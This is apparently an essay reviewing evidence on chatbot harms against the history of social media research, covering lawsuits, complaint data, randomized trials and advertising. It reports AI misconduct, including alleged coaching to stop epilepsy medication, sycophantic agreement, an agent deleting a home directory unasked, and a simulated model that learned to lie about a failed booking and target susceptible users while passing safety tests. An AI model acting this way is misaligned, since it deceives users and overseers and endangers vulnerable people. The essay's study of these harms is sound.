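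The number of cases kept growing through 2026. Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents plaintiffs, announced three new suits in October. One concerns the death of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon. His parents say that he asked ChatGPT about ending his life 23 days before he died and that OpenAI alerted nobody, according to LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026). Eight US states have sued separately over harm to users, according to Black Enterprise's *OpenAI Sued After ChatGPT Allegedly Coached A User To Stop Seizure Medication* (2026), which cites Reuters.

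The suit over Bowen Wan, filed on 27 October 2026, shows how much a transcript can add to evidence of harm. Wan, a 31-year-old software engineer with severe epilepsy, died in February. With job interviews coming up, she had worried that her medication was affecting her speech, and in January she had asked ChatGPT about reducing it. Her parents allege that GPT-4o produced a schedule for stopping the drug over about 25 days and at times encouraged her not to tell her doctors.

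City News Service's *Parents Sue OpenAI After Daughter Dies During ChatGPT-Advised Drug Taper* reports that a New York Times review of the daughter's chat history found she had expressed concern about the reduction at least 158 times. Her neurologist said that advising her to stop a drug that was working would have been malpractice. The medical examiner attributed the death to epilepsy, and a test found the drug in her blood at about a fifth of the lowest usual therapeutic level.

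Together, the bad advice in the chat history and the absence of the drug in her blood test make it quite plausible that the advice contributed to her death, though she might have stopped the medication without it. K.G.M.'s lawyers had no comparable record of what Instagram had shown her and how she had responded at each step. Her case reached a verdict about 14 years after she began using YouTube, while Wan's parents sued within ten months of their daughter's first question about reducing the drug. OpenAI called the death heartbreaking and said it involved an older model that the company no longer offers. No court had ruled on the claims when the case was reported, and the claims in the other suits described here are also still allegations.

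These lawsuits can't show how common such harm is. A family is likely to sue only if somebody dies or falls seriously ill, the relatives find the chat history, and it contains something shocking. Someone ChatGPT persuaded to call a crisis line has no reason to sue. Slower harms, such as a gradual loss of confidence in one's own judgement, would rarely lead to a lawsuit.

### Complaints in public posts

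People also describe their experiences on public forums. In *Move Fast and Mend Things*, Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) from Google and the University of Edinburgh collected 5.7 million posts from 1,000 Reddit communities between January 2025 and June 2026. They used a language model to pick out about 575,000 posts on harms from AI and sort them into 12 categories with 47 subcategories.

Of the selected posts, 45% expressed general frustration and 14% described psychological distress. The method is most useful for sudden events. Posts by users grieving for a lost AI companion surged in August 2025, when OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, and again in February 2026, when it retired GPT-4o permanently. Each surge was visible within days, much sooner than in incident databases that rely on formal reports or press coverage.

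Those surges also show how quickly a model can become hard to withdraw. In April 2025 OpenAI removed a version of GPT-4o that was a few days old, and users were relieved. In August it tried to remove the model altogether, but brought it back after users who had grown attached to it protested. GPT-4o was therefore still available in January 2026, when Wan asked about her medication. A newer model might have given her the same advice, so nobody can say that keeping GPT-4o available caused her death.

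The filter selects some posts that don't concern AI harms and misses some that do. Rowe and colleagues checked 100 posts by hand, half of which the model had selected. They report that 70% of the selected posts concerned AI harms and that the model had found 97% of the harm posts in the sample. The 97% figure is probably too high for the full collection. It implies that the model missed one harm post among the 50 it rejected. In the full collection, the model rejected up to nine posts for every one it kept, so if it missed one in 50 of those, it found only about 80% of the harm posts. A single miss is too few to give a reliable rate, but when a filter rejects most posts, a sample with equal numbers of selected and rejected posts will overstate the share of harm posts it finds.

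The number of posts can also rise without AI becoming more harmful to each user. ChatGPT's weekly users doubled from 500 million to a billion between April 2025 and August 2026, so complaints about it could have doubled with no change in the risk to any one person. Rowe and colleagues partly avoid this problem by focusing on complaints that grew faster than the collection as a whole, such as those about AI agents that act without permission. In one case, an agent deleted a user's entire home directory while they were away.

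The larger limitation is that people can post only about harms they notice. A harm as small as the 0.03 SD effect on polarization that Stray and colleagues measured would probably never appear in such data, however many posts the researchers collected. More than 70% of the posts described harm to the writer, and the team found too few about concentration of power, for example, to make it a category. Reddit's users are also younger, more often male and more highly educated than the general population.

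### Who can check the figures

Outsiders can search Reddit themselves, but only the companies hold the full conversation logs, so the public has to rely on each company's account of its own product. Anthropic's team published the instructions it gave to its grading model, so other researchers can apply the same definitions to transcripts they already have, but they can't re-grade the original 1.5 million conversations. OpenAI consulted more than 170 clinicians, but it recruited them itself, and the shares it published depend on its own definitions and classifiers. The companies have a good reason to keep the logs private, since few people would want strangers to read what they told a chatbot when they were suicidal.

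Outsiders who can't see a company's logs can open test accounts and pose as users. The non-profit Common Sense Media did this with more than a dozen teenage accounts and found that ChatGPT often alerted parents late or not at all when testers discussed suicide, self-harm or eating disorders. OpenAI replied that linking a parent's account can take hours and that most of the testing might have finished before the alerts were active. Common Sense Media said that some of its accounts had been linked for long enough and that none had produced a timely alert, according to The Korea Times. OpenAI's records should show when the alerts on each account became active, but the testers can't see those records.

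## Controlled studies of language models and their users

Randomized studies of chatbot users provide the comparison groups that logs and lawsuits lack.

### Advice about quarrels

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, first measured how readily chatbots take the user's side. Across 11 models, the chatbots endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. The researchers also tested chatbots on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly, using only posts where the community had judged the poster to be in the wrong. The chatbots sided with the poster in 51% of these cases.

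In their most realistic experiment, 800 Americans recalled a conflict from their own lives and discussed it with a chatbot for eight turns. Some got a chatbot that affirmed what they had done, and others got one that disapproved. Afterwards, on seven-point scales, people with the affirming chatbot rated themselves about one point more in the right and half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They also rated its replies about 9% higher in quality and said they were more likely to use it again. A developer choosing between the two by user ratings would have released the affirming one.

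The experiment had no neutral chatbot because, Cheng and colleagues explain, people often took "neutral" replies as agreement. Without one, the experiment can't separate the effect of agreement from the effect of disapproval. A gap in willingness to apologise could arise because agreement lowered it, disapproval raised it, or both. The chatbots also heard only one side of each quarrel, so some participants may have been right not to apologise. That problem matters less in two companion experiments, which found larger effects when 1,605 people imagined themselves in disputes that a Reddit community had already judged.

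In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) followed 1,364 American adults for three weeks. Participants in three groups each had 12 conversations with a chatbot about situations such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. The chatbot agreed with participants in one group, stayed neutral in another and challenged them in the third. A fourth group had no chatbot.

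People who used the agreeable chatbot rated their satisfaction with their real social lives at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 among those who used the neutral one, a difference of 0.20 standard deviations. They were nearly as inclined to take a personal problem to the chatbot as to friends and family. They spent as much time with other people as the neutral group did.

Ibrahim and colleagues named four main outcomes in advance, and only the preference for advice from the chatbot clearly changed. The other three were feeling understood by other people, intellectual humility and rating oneself above others. The satisfaction result came from an exploratory measure. It also can't show whether people would have been happier without a chatbot, because satisfaction was one of the weekly questions and the group without a chatbot answered only the first and last surveys.

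In a separate experiment with 1,099 people, participants did not blame the other person more, or consider that person's perspective less, after one conversation with the agreeable chatbot than after one with the neutral chatbot. The questions differed from those Cheng and colleagues asked, but the result makes it more likely that disapproval produced part of the effect they found.

### Loneliness and attachment

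In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), Fang, Liu and colleagues at MIT and OpenAI asked 981 adults to use ChatGPT (GPT-4o) for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned people to text, a neutral voice or an emotionally engaging voice, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or topics of their choice.

*Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) reports that people who used ChatGPT for longer each day were lonelier, socialised less and were more emotionally dependent on the chatbot at the end of the month-long study. This held after the researchers adjusted for people's earlier scores. But people chose how long to chat, so these are only correlations. The study's preregistered questions were about voice and topic rather than time.

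The comparisons between randomly assigned groups gave mixed results. For the same time spent chatting, people using either of the two voices were slightly less lonely and less dependent than people using text. People assigned personal topics were slightly lonelier, but less dependent, than those free to choose their topics. The differences in loneliness were 0.03 or 0.04, which is about 0.05 SD if the figures are points on the study's four-point scale.

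Adjusting for time also undoes some of the benefit of randomization, because the type of chatbot affected how long people used it. They averaged 6.2 minutes a day with the engaging voice and 4.4 with text, so someone who spent six minutes a day was typical of the engaging-voice group but unusually keen for the text group. If keen users tend to become dependent, the adjustment would make the engaging voice look protective even if it had no effect.

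Loneliness and socialising fell slightly over the month across all the groups. The study had no group without a chatbot, so Fang and colleagues warn that holidays or the season could explain both changes.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, and the University of Oxford ran a trial reported in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025). They assigned 2,028 British adults to five versions of Llama-3.1-70B that differed in how much they sought a relationship with the user. Participants chatted for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

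The researchers made the five versions with a steering vector, a list of numbers that they added to the model's internal activations as it produced each reply:

h′ = h + λv

Here h is the model's ordinary internal state, v is a direction associated with seeking a relationship, and λ is the dose. At λ = 1 the model joked, described feelings and showed interest in the user. At λ = −1 it was cold and formal. Users can persuade a chatbot to ignore its written instructions, but they can't easily override a change to its internal state.

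After the first conversation, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the gap was 4 points, because people had tired of the warm versions and come to like the cold ones more. A developer who collected ratings only after first conversations would have overestimated the lasting advantage of warmth almost threefold. If both trends had continued at the same rate, the gap would have closed after about 12 more conversations.

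Attachment did not fade in the same way. Users of the warm versions reported about 6 points more sadness when conversations ended and about 6 points more interest in future AI companionship. This sadness rose over the month in every group, mostly in the final week, when people were about to lose access.

Kirk and colleagues looked for signs of dependency by finding people who liked the chatbot less over time but became sadder about parting from it. They found this pattern in 23% of participants. That figure is not alarming in itself, because about 41% came to like the chatbot less and 68% became sadder at parting, so 28% would have shown both if the two changes were unrelated. The difference between the randomly assigned groups is better evidence. About one more person showed the pattern for every 23 given a warm version instead of a cold one.

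Warmth made no detectable difference to emotional or social health after four weeks. The 95% range for emotional health, −0.05 to 0.05 SD, excludes a large average effect but not a small harm spread across many people. In the earlier example of depression scores, a shift of 0.05 SD produced about 2,800 extra cases per million people.

The topic of conversation may have mattered slightly more. After a month, emotional health was 0.06 SD worse among people assigned to discuss their emotions than among those assigned to discuss British politics. Kirk and colleagues also compared both groups with another 1,506 people who had only one conversation. The emotions group was no worse off than these people, while the politics group was better off. Discussing emotions may therefore have failed to help rather than caused harm, but the researchers did not randomly assign people to one conversation or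 a month of them.

### Practice and examinations

The clearest case of an immediate benefit followed by a loss comes from *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, in which Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) tested GPT-4 as an aid in mathematics. According to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, nearly 1,000 pupils at a large Turkish high school took part in autumn 2023, in four 90-minute sessions that covered about 15% of the course.

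*Generative AI Can Harm Learning* compared three groups of pupils. One group practised with a chatbot that worked much like ChatGPT, another with a tutor version given instructions meant to protect learning, and the third without AI. According to the abstract, reproduced on downes.ca, the ordinary chatbot improved performance in practice by 48% and the tutor by 127%. When pupils later worked without help, those who had used the ordinary chatbot did 17% worse than those who had never had AI. The tutor's instructions essentially eliminated this loss.

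To make the percentages concrete, suppose pupils without AI scored 30 out of 100 both in practice and in the examination.

| Group | Practice score | Unaided examination score |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 30 | 30 |
| Ordinary chatbot | 44 | 25 |
| Tutor version | 68 | About 30 |

A school that looked only at practice scores would conclude that both chatbots worked. Knowledge at Wharton's *Without Guardrails Generative AI Can Harm Education* reports that pupils who used AI overestimated how much they had learned, so the school could not rely on them to correct this mistake.

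The experiment covered part of one term, so it can't show whether the affected pupils caught up by the following year. A later paper, *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), reports a similar loss of unaided performance in its title. But finding out whether such a loss lasts requires testing the same people again months after they stop using AI. If a week of ordinary lessons restores what the pupils lost, the 17% matters much less than if they never recover it.

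### Training on simulated users

In the trials described so far, the chatbot did not learn from its users' reactions. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, simulated what could happen if it did. Five months later, OpenAI used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in training the GPT-4o update that it had to withdraw.

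Williams and colleagues started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that behaved well in most of their tests. Other language models played the users and rated its replies. The researchers trained the chatbot to give more replies like those that got a thumbs-up and fewer like those that got a thumbs-down, then collected new conversations and repeated the process.

Within a few rounds, the chatbot began encouraging simulated users who wanted to take drugs or steal. In another setting, it had to book tickets with a tool that returned an error. Users disliked hearing about errors and couldn't see the tool, so the chatbot learned to claim that the booking had succeeded.

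In these first tests, every simulated user rewarded bad behaviour. The researchers then reduced the share of such users to 2% in a therapy-like setting, and gave them descriptions that made them sound gullible or overdependent. The chatbot learned to recognise these users and encourage their harmful plans, while still giving everyone else sensible advice.

Suppose sensible advice pleases 80% of ordinary users and 20% of susceptible ones, while harmful encouragement pleases 10% of ordinary users and 90% of susceptible ones. If 2% of users are susceptible, a chatbot that always gives sensible advice pleases 78.8% of users, one that always encourages harm pleases 11.6%, and one that encourages harm only in susceptible users pleases 80.2%. Training for approval therefore favours targeting susceptible users, yet the company would see its ratings rise by only 1.4 percentage points.

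Standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language did not detect the change when 2% of users were susceptible. Adding ordinary safety training data, even when it made up three quarters of the total, barely reduced the harm but did improve scores on the safety tests. The researchers also had another model remove harmful conversations before training. This often helped, but in the booking task the chatbot stopped lying about the ticket and began talking users out of the trip.

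No real people took part, and the researchers had set up the simulated users to reward harmful replies. The results therefore show that a model can learn during training to find and exploit such users if they exist, but not how many there are or how often commercial models behave this way.

Later work has not found a simple fix. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) uses versions of three of the same settings and reports that safety training could increase or reduce harmful behaviour, depending on the setting's design. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, most attempts to train models against manipulation have had mixed success or require cumbersome evaluations.

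*RLHS* (2025) proposes delaying the rating instead. After a user acts on the chatbot's advice, say by buying a product, a model simulates the outcome and the rater scores the advice based on that outcome. If the simulation is accurate, this removes the reward for persuading someone that a bad purchase is a good one. Practical details, such as whether a television has the right sockets, are easier to simulate than personal outcomes, such as whether someone will regret a divorce.

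### How badly approval misleads

In several of these studies, what people liked in the moment poorly predicted what researchers measured later. The later measurements often showed no benefit rather than a harm, so immediate approval seems to exaggerate benefits more reliably than it conceals harms. People who talked to the warm models for a month were attached to them but no healthier. The pupils with the ordinary chatbot, however, ended up worse at mathematics than those without it.

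The measures don't always diverge. The tutor version produced the best practice scores and little or no later loss. Users can also reject too much of something they enjoy in moderation. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, the most relationship-seeking model was less popular than a moderately warm one. Fang and colleagues also question the assumption that a more human-like chatbot draws people in more emotionally, because at average levels of use, the engaging voice did not lead to more dependence than text.

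Asking users better questions might help, though the evidence is inconsistent. Kirk's participants found warm models more engaging but not more helpful, which fits the absence of any health benefit. Ratings of helpfulness alone would not have favoured warmth. But participants in the three-week trial by Ibrahim and colleagues rated the agreeable chatbot as more helpful too, so users don't always separate what is pleasant from what is useful.

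Chatbots can also change people's minds for the better. *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), cited by Cheng and colleagues, found that talking with an AI produced a lasting reduction in people's conspiracy beliefs. These conversations challenged what people believed, so a chatbot that always agreed with its users could not have had the same effect.

The choice of situations probably makes the gap look more common than it is. Ibrahim and colleagues chose topics in which the user was considering something unwise, because agreement would do the most harm there. Williams and colleagues picked settings where they expected manipulation to appear. These choices make sense for testing whether a problem can occur, but they don't show how often it occurs in ordinary use. When a programmer asks for help with an error, for example, a reply that works is likely to please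 the programmer immediately and later.

### Weeks of study and years of use

| Study | Length of use | Model | Model released | Results public | Model's age at publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bastani and colleagues | Four 90-minute sessions | GPT-4 | March 2023 | July 2024 | 16 months |
| Fang and colleagues | 28 days | GPT-4o | May 2024 | March 2025 | 10 months |
| Kirk and colleagues | 4 weeks | Llama-3.1-70B | July 2024 | December 2025 | 17 months |
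| Ibrahim and colleagues | 3 weeks | GPT-4o (November 2024 version) | November 2024 | May 2026 | 18 months |

Participants in the study by Fang and colleagues spent an average of 5.3 minutes a day with ChatGPT, or about two and a half hours over the month. Someone who used it for 15 minutes a day would reach that total in ten days and about 90 hours in a year. ChatGPT opened to the public in November 2022, so its earliest users have now had almost four years with it.

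Researchers can't assume that trends seen over a month will continue. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, sadness at parting rose by 1.9 points a week. At that rate it would rise by about 100 points in a year, the full length of the scale. The increase must therefore slow at some point, but four weeks of data can't show when, or whether attachment later fades. Ibrahim and colleagues also leave open whether the effects they found would grow or level off over months or years.

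Many participants in these experiments had used chatbots before. In the study by Fang and colleagues, nearly half already used ChatGPT's text version at least a few times a week. Like the trials that paid people to leave Facebook for a month, these experiments can miss effects that built up earlier. The chatbot experiments also mostly involve adults. The average age in the Fang study was about 40, so we can learn little from it about how asking a chatbot for advice throughout adolescence affects a child.

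Publication delays these studies much less than it delayed most of the feed experiments, which took two years or more to appear. Ibrahim and colleagues finished their experiments in April 2026 and released the results in May. Cheng, Lee and colleagues released a preprint in October 2025, about five months before the journal version. But a trial that needs five years of use would still take more than five years.

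Even the fast studies often describe old models. OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, while Ibrahim and colleagues were still running experiments with a version of it. The retirement affects their finding about agreement less than it would affect a claim about GPT-4o itself, because they instructed the same model to agree or stay neutral. People may well react similarly to agreement from a newer model. Researchers can separately measure how often the newer model agrees with users by testing the model, without waiting weeks for its users to change.

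## How far the comparison with language models holds

Companies adjust both feeds and chatbots based on responses people give within minutes, while the outcomes that matter may take years to appear. But the two products differ in many ways, some of which make harm easier to find or fix. The table compares chatbots and other language models with a typical feed ranked for engagement.

| Feature of language models | Detecting harm | Correcting harm |
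|---|---|---|
| What developers optimize | Somewhat easier | Similar |
| How revenue depends on use | Similar | Easier with subscriptions than with advertising |
| Speed of adoption | Harder | Harder |
| Replacement of models | Mixed | Easier for faults of one version |
| Private exposure | Harder for outsiders | Harder, with less outside pressure |
| Weaker effects between users | Easier | Similar |
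| Readable transcripts | Easier, mainly for the company | Easier |
| Rollback | Similar | Easy for hosted models, impossible for downloaded copies |
| People without the product | Easier for now | Similar |
| Use by agents and institutions | Mixed | Harder once work depends on the model |

### What developers optimize

If a user watches a recommended video to the end, the feed records a success, and nothing else in its logs could show that the recommendation was a mistake. A language model's developer can often check an answer by running the code or redoing the calculation. OpenAI's reward signals include correctness as well as users' approval, so training can discourage some answers that are pleasing but false. Checking for correctness doesn't help much when a user asks whether to leave a job, because nobody can check the answer in time.

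Chatbots are also easier than feeds for outsiders to test. Most users of a chatbot talk to the same model, so a researcher can ask it one question a thousand times and learn something about the answers other users get. A feed depends on each user's friends and past behaviour. Chatbots that remember earlier conversations are losing this advantage, because their replies increasingly depend on the user too.

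### Subscriptions and advertising

Facebook and YouTube earn most of their money from advertising, so more viewing brings in more revenue. A chatbot subscriber pays the same monthly fee for ten messages as for a thousand, and every message uses the company's computing power. In a comment on Vendrov and Nixon's *Aligning Recommender Systems as Cause Area* (2019), a Netflix engineer argued that subscriptions give a company a reason to maximize subscribers instead of viewing time, but added that this serves people well only if their spending reflects what they want. A lonely user might keep paying because he has become attached to the chatbot.

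Most ChatGPT users don't subscribe to its Plus or Pro plans. *ChatGPT Shows Ads*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, cites a reported 35 million subscribers among 800 million weekly users in October 2025, or about 4%. OpenAI began testing ads in early 2026. By 21 October it was offering them in 89 countries, and more than 100,000 advertisers had run campaigns, according to CNA's *OpenAI expands ChatGPT ads to 26 more countries*. The ads appear only on the free plan and the cheap Go plan.

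Advertising still earns OpenAI little per person. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) reports advertising revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year and more than a billion weekly users, so each user brings in at most about a dollar a year, while an American on the Go plan pays $96 a year. But OpenAI's goal is $100 billion in advertising revenue by 2030, according to Axios' *OpenAI launches self-serve ad platform* (2026). Even with three billion users, that would be about $33 a year per user.

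OpenAI says it keeps advertisements separate from ChatGPT's answers, but the labels have become less conspicuous. AdExchanger's *ChatGPT Ads Is Expanding To New Markets And Exploring New Ad Formats* describes a change from a shaded box with "sponsored" at the top to a format with no box and a label off to one side. CNA reports that OpenAI has also begun testing agents sponsored by businesses. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 New Countries* (2026) quotes the company as exploring "more native ways" for businesses to reach users. Advertising gives OpenAI a financial reason to prolong conversations, much as Facebook has a reason to prolong scrolling, but these reports do not show that advertisers have influenced the answers.

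AdExchanger reports that many advertisers want better measurement before they spend more, and OpenAI is working on it. The company may therefore learn within days whether a conversation led someone to buy a mattress, but it has less commercial reason to find out whether the buyer regretted the purchase a year later.

### Growth and replacement

ChatGPT grew from 100 million weekly users in late 2023 to 700 million in August 2025, according to figures cited in *LLM Harms* (Chen, Atkinson and colleagues, 2025). If nobody left, six of every seven users in August 2025 had joined in under two years, which is less time than most of the feed experiments took to be published.

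Mansfield, Ghai and colleagues (2025) write in *From Social Media to Artificial Intelligence* that children have also taken up generative AI faster than they took up social media. They cite a 2023 report in which Ofcom, the UK communications regulator, found that two in five children aged 7 to 12 and four in five aged 13 to 17 used generative AI.

Companies replace chatbot models quickly too. GPT-4o lasted 21 months in ChatGPT. Companies change feeds even more often, but usually in small, unannounced steps, whereas the release of a named model gives researchers a date from which to look for changes in users. Researchers who rely on the name can still miss updates, since the sycophantic version of April 2025 was also called GPT-4o.

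Replacing a model may remove a fault before anyone has identified it, but it won't remove a harm that comes from something all chatbots share. For example, if pupils learn less because a chatbot does their homework, a more capable model could make the problem worse, and a study of an older model would still be useful.

### Private use and effects on other people

Millions of people can see a popular Facebook post, so NewsWhip could count divisive articles without Facebook's help. Conversations with chatbots are private by default, and most of the young people in RAND's survey who had asked one for emotional advice had told nobody about it. Many users could have the same bad experience before any two of them discussed it. Personalized feeds were already partly private, so chatbots differ from them in degree.

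Private use makes experiments cleaner. Dean and colleagues explain that on a recommender platform, viewers' choices influence what creators make, which changes what other viewers can see. A chatbot's reply to one user doesn't appear in another user's conversation. Researchers who randomly assign people to a flattering or a neutral model therefore have less reason to worry about spillover than researchers who change individual Facebook feeds.

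This advantage disappears when people compete. Suppose 200 people apply for 100 jobs, and a randomly chosen half use a chatbot to write their applications. If 60 people in that half get jobs and 40 in the other half do, the trial will suggest that the chatbot raises a person's chances by 20 percentage points. But if all 200 used it, there would still be only 100 jobs, and the average gain would be zero.

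Chatbot output can also reach people who don't use chatbots. In *Let's Not Make the Same Mistakes with AI That We Made with Social Media* (2024), the data scientist Nathan Sanders and the security technologist Bruce Schneier mention a network of more than 1,100 Twitter accounts that appeared to use ChatGPT. A trial that compared individual ChatGPT users with non-users would miss any effect those accounts had on people in both groups.

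### Transcripts and rollback

Engineers can use transcripts to test corrections as well as to find harms. After finding a bad conversation, they can give the user's messages to a new model and read its replies. This test is imperfect, because a real user would have responded differently to better replies. Engineers can also re-rank an old feed with a new recommender, but they can't tell from the new order of posts whether the user would have been better off.

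These advantages mostly benefit the company. Mansfield and colleagues point out that technology companies have very rarely given independent scientists access to their data on users' behaviour, and people have even more reason to keep their conversations private than their clicks.

OpenAI withdrew a bad update within days, and Facebook could have reversed its 2018 ranking change about as quickly. But some developers publish a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained network, and anyone who has downloaded them can keep using the model even if the developer later discovers that it causes harm. *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) puts these open-weight models only months behind the most capable closed ones. Feeds have no close equivalent to open weights. X has published ranking code, but its feed still runs on the company's own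 servers, so the company can still change it.

### People who don't use chatbots

Chen and colleagues report that 34% of American adults had used ChatGPT by mid-2025, so about two thirds had not and could serve as a comparison group. Non-users probably differ from users in age and occupation, so comparing the two groups wouldn't establish how ChatGPT affects people. Still, non-users would be easier to find than teenagers who have never used social media.

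Researchers who study particular uses of chatbots should be able to find a comparison group of non-users for longer. In RAND's survey, about four in five young people had not asked a chatbot for emotional advice. But it is becoming harder to define who doesn't use language models at all. Mansfield and colleagues expect companies to build AI into the apps that children use at home and at school, so a child who never opens a chatbot may still read a language model's output every day.

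### Use by institutions

By mid-2024, 65% of firms reported using generative AI regularly, according to Chen and colleagues. When an employer screens applications with a language model, the model may harm applicants who never use it. They can't give its output a thumbs-down and may not know that a model was involved.

Institutions also keep records that individuals don't. A hospital that uses a model to draft discharge instructions can compare readmission rates in wards that use it and wards that don't. Nobody keeps similar records of people who ask a chatbot about their marriages. But a hospital that has reorganized its staff around a model can't easily stop using it, even if the records show a problem. This is closer to Collingridge's original dilemma than anything about feeds, because the evidence may arrive in time and the change may still be expensive.

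### Repeating the lesson of social media

Sanders and Schneier apply the lesson of social media to AI almost directly. They argue that advertising, surveillance, virality, lock-in and monopoly made social media harmful, and that AI shares all five. They conclude that governments should act early this time by enforcing antitrust law, making it easier to move personal data between services and limiting advertising in AI products. They also want governments to build public alternatives to commercial models.

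Their prediction that companies would come under pressure to put advertisements into conversations has held up well, since OpenAI began testing them about two years later. The protests over GPT-4o also support their warning about lock-in, which was that treating a chatbot as a friend or therapist could make it hard to leave.

Other parts of the comparison are weaker. A chatbot's output usually needs a social network to go viral, and a monopoly is less likely if open-weight models remain only months behind the leading models. Much of social media's harm to children and politics is also still disputed, but Sanders and Schneier treat it as settled, which weakens their case for early regulation.

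### Preparing for harms nobody predicted

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor draw a different lesson in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They think AI's risks are too hard to identify before people start using it, so governments should invest in resilience, the capacity to limit damage and recover. In a guide in their newsletter of the same name, they cite social media as an example of unpredictable effects. They say the harmful effects of chatbots' sycophancy surprised most observers, while many people's predictions that AI would manipulate elections had not come true. Rules written in 2022 against the most widely expected harms might therefore have missed sycophancy.

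In the guide, Narayanan and Kapoor say they should have made it clearer that resilience matters for diffuse risks as well as catastrophes. They later argued that governments need a stronger justification for restricting a technology when the harm is only anticipated. They think ordinary policymaking can handle most of AI's risks.

Narayanan and Kapoor's approach works best for harms such as cyberattacks, where victims usually discover that something is wrong. A country can't recover from a small shift in everyone's mood or skills if nobody has noticed it. They expect AI's effects to arrive gradually, which gives institutions time to adapt to visible changes but makes diffuse harms harder to spot.

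Kapoor and Narayanan partly answer this objection by making better evidence a policy goal. They recommend monitoring how people use AI and requiring reports of adverse events, and they warn that databases compiled from news stories contain only what journalists chose to cover. But resilience depends on government agencies doing routine work well, and they admit that the US federal government has a poor record at this.

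### Repeating the mistakes of social media research

Mansfield and colleagues worry that research on children and AI will repeat the mistakes of research on social media. They examined 25 of the most widely discussed recent reviews of technology and young people's mental health. Eleven of the 12 systematic reviews assessed the quality of the studies they covered, but only four combined those assessments with their main findings.

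Some critics think researchers too often blamed one technology for trends with many causes, and relied on young people's own estimates of screen time. Most studies also left out teenagers in poorer countries. The critics think measuring total time with AI would be even less informative, because children will encounter it in so many forms.

They are equally worried about policies based on weak evidence. From 2011 to 2021, South Korea barred under-16s from online games between midnight and 6 a.m., and they cite research suggesting that the law had no effect. In 2026, Meta agreed to block teenagers' access to its platforms during the same six hours.

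Researchers studying chatbots have avoided some of these mistakes. Bastani and colleagues ran a randomized trial within about a year of ChatGPT's launch, whereas the best-known Facebook deactivation trial took place 14 years after Facebook launched. But most later chatbot trials recruited adults, so the warning about research on children still applies.

### The promise of faster feedback

Vendrov and Nixon argued in 2019 that people who wanted to make future AI safe should start with recommender systems. They expected work on systems with so many users to provide "much tighter feedback loops" and quickly separate good ideas from bad ones. They guessed that about 100 more people working directly on the problem could solve much of it within a few years.

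Feedback was slow on the outcomes they cared about most. They wanted recommenders to serve what users would choose with more information and time to think, but companies got quick results mainly on engagement. The Netflix engineer asked in another comment how anyone could recognize progress without a way to measure whether a recommender served its users' interests. The academics who worked with Meta published more than two years after their fieldwork.

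Vendrov and Nixon had a stronger case about some technical problems. Spammers and governments constantly try to manipulate recommenders, so engineers can quickly find out whether their defences work. Recommender research has since benefited from language models, which Piccardi and Stray and their colleagues used to judge posts.

### Doubts about the original harms

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, replied to Vendrov and Nixon that they had given very little evidence that recommenders caused harm. He wasn't convinced that recommenders were harmless either, but he thought that without a clear problem to fix, people could easily make a recommender worse while trying to improve it. In October 2021, Vendrov and Nixon added a note accepting that the evidence of specific harms was "quite weak and speculative".

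Sceptics can therefore draw the opposite lesson from social media, that people became alarmed too soon. Mansfield and colleagues place concern about social media in a long series of worries about new media, including television and video games. Shah's criticism was fair at the time. Experiments on X have since shown that ranking can change political opinions and feelings towards opponents, but the effects are small enough that people can still reasonably disagree about how much they matter.

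### Proven harm and years of uncertainty

The evidence on teenagers' mental health and on polarization is too disputed to show with confidence that feeds did serious damage. This weakens the argument, made by some people, that feeds did such damage before anyone could prove it and chatbots may do the same. The argument also requires some reason to expect chatbots to affect people in a similar way.

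A weaker claim is that companies and governments spent more than a decade making decisions about feeds without knowing how harmful they were, and could do the same with chatbots for just as long. Not knowing would be a problem even if feeds turned out to be harmless, because people also make damaging decisions to prevent harms that don't exist.

Suppose a chatbot feature has a 30% chance of being harmful. If the feature is kept, society loses 10 units a year if it is harmful and nothing if it is harmless. If it is removed, society loses 2 units a year in either case, because people lose something useful. The average loss from keeping it is 3 units a year, so a government that can't learn more should remove it and accept the loss of 2.

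If the government knew the truth, it would remove the feature only when it was harmful, with an average loss of 0.6 units a year. Not knowing therefore adds a loss of 1.4 units a year, or 14 over a decade. All of this added loss comes from cases in which the government removes a harmless feature. People who think the alarm about social media was false therefore have as much reason to want early evidence as people who think it came too late.

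The weaker claim supports spending money on better evidence, but it doesn't show what to do in the meantime. If the chance of harm were 10% instead of 30%, keeping the feature would mean a loss of 1 unit a year on average and removing it would still mean a loss of 2, so the government should leave it in place. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that nobody has a sound basis for estimating such probabilities for AI. If they are right, better evidence is still worth having, but this calculation can't be used to decide whether to restrict a chatbot before that evidence arrives.

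### Slow changes and sudden failures

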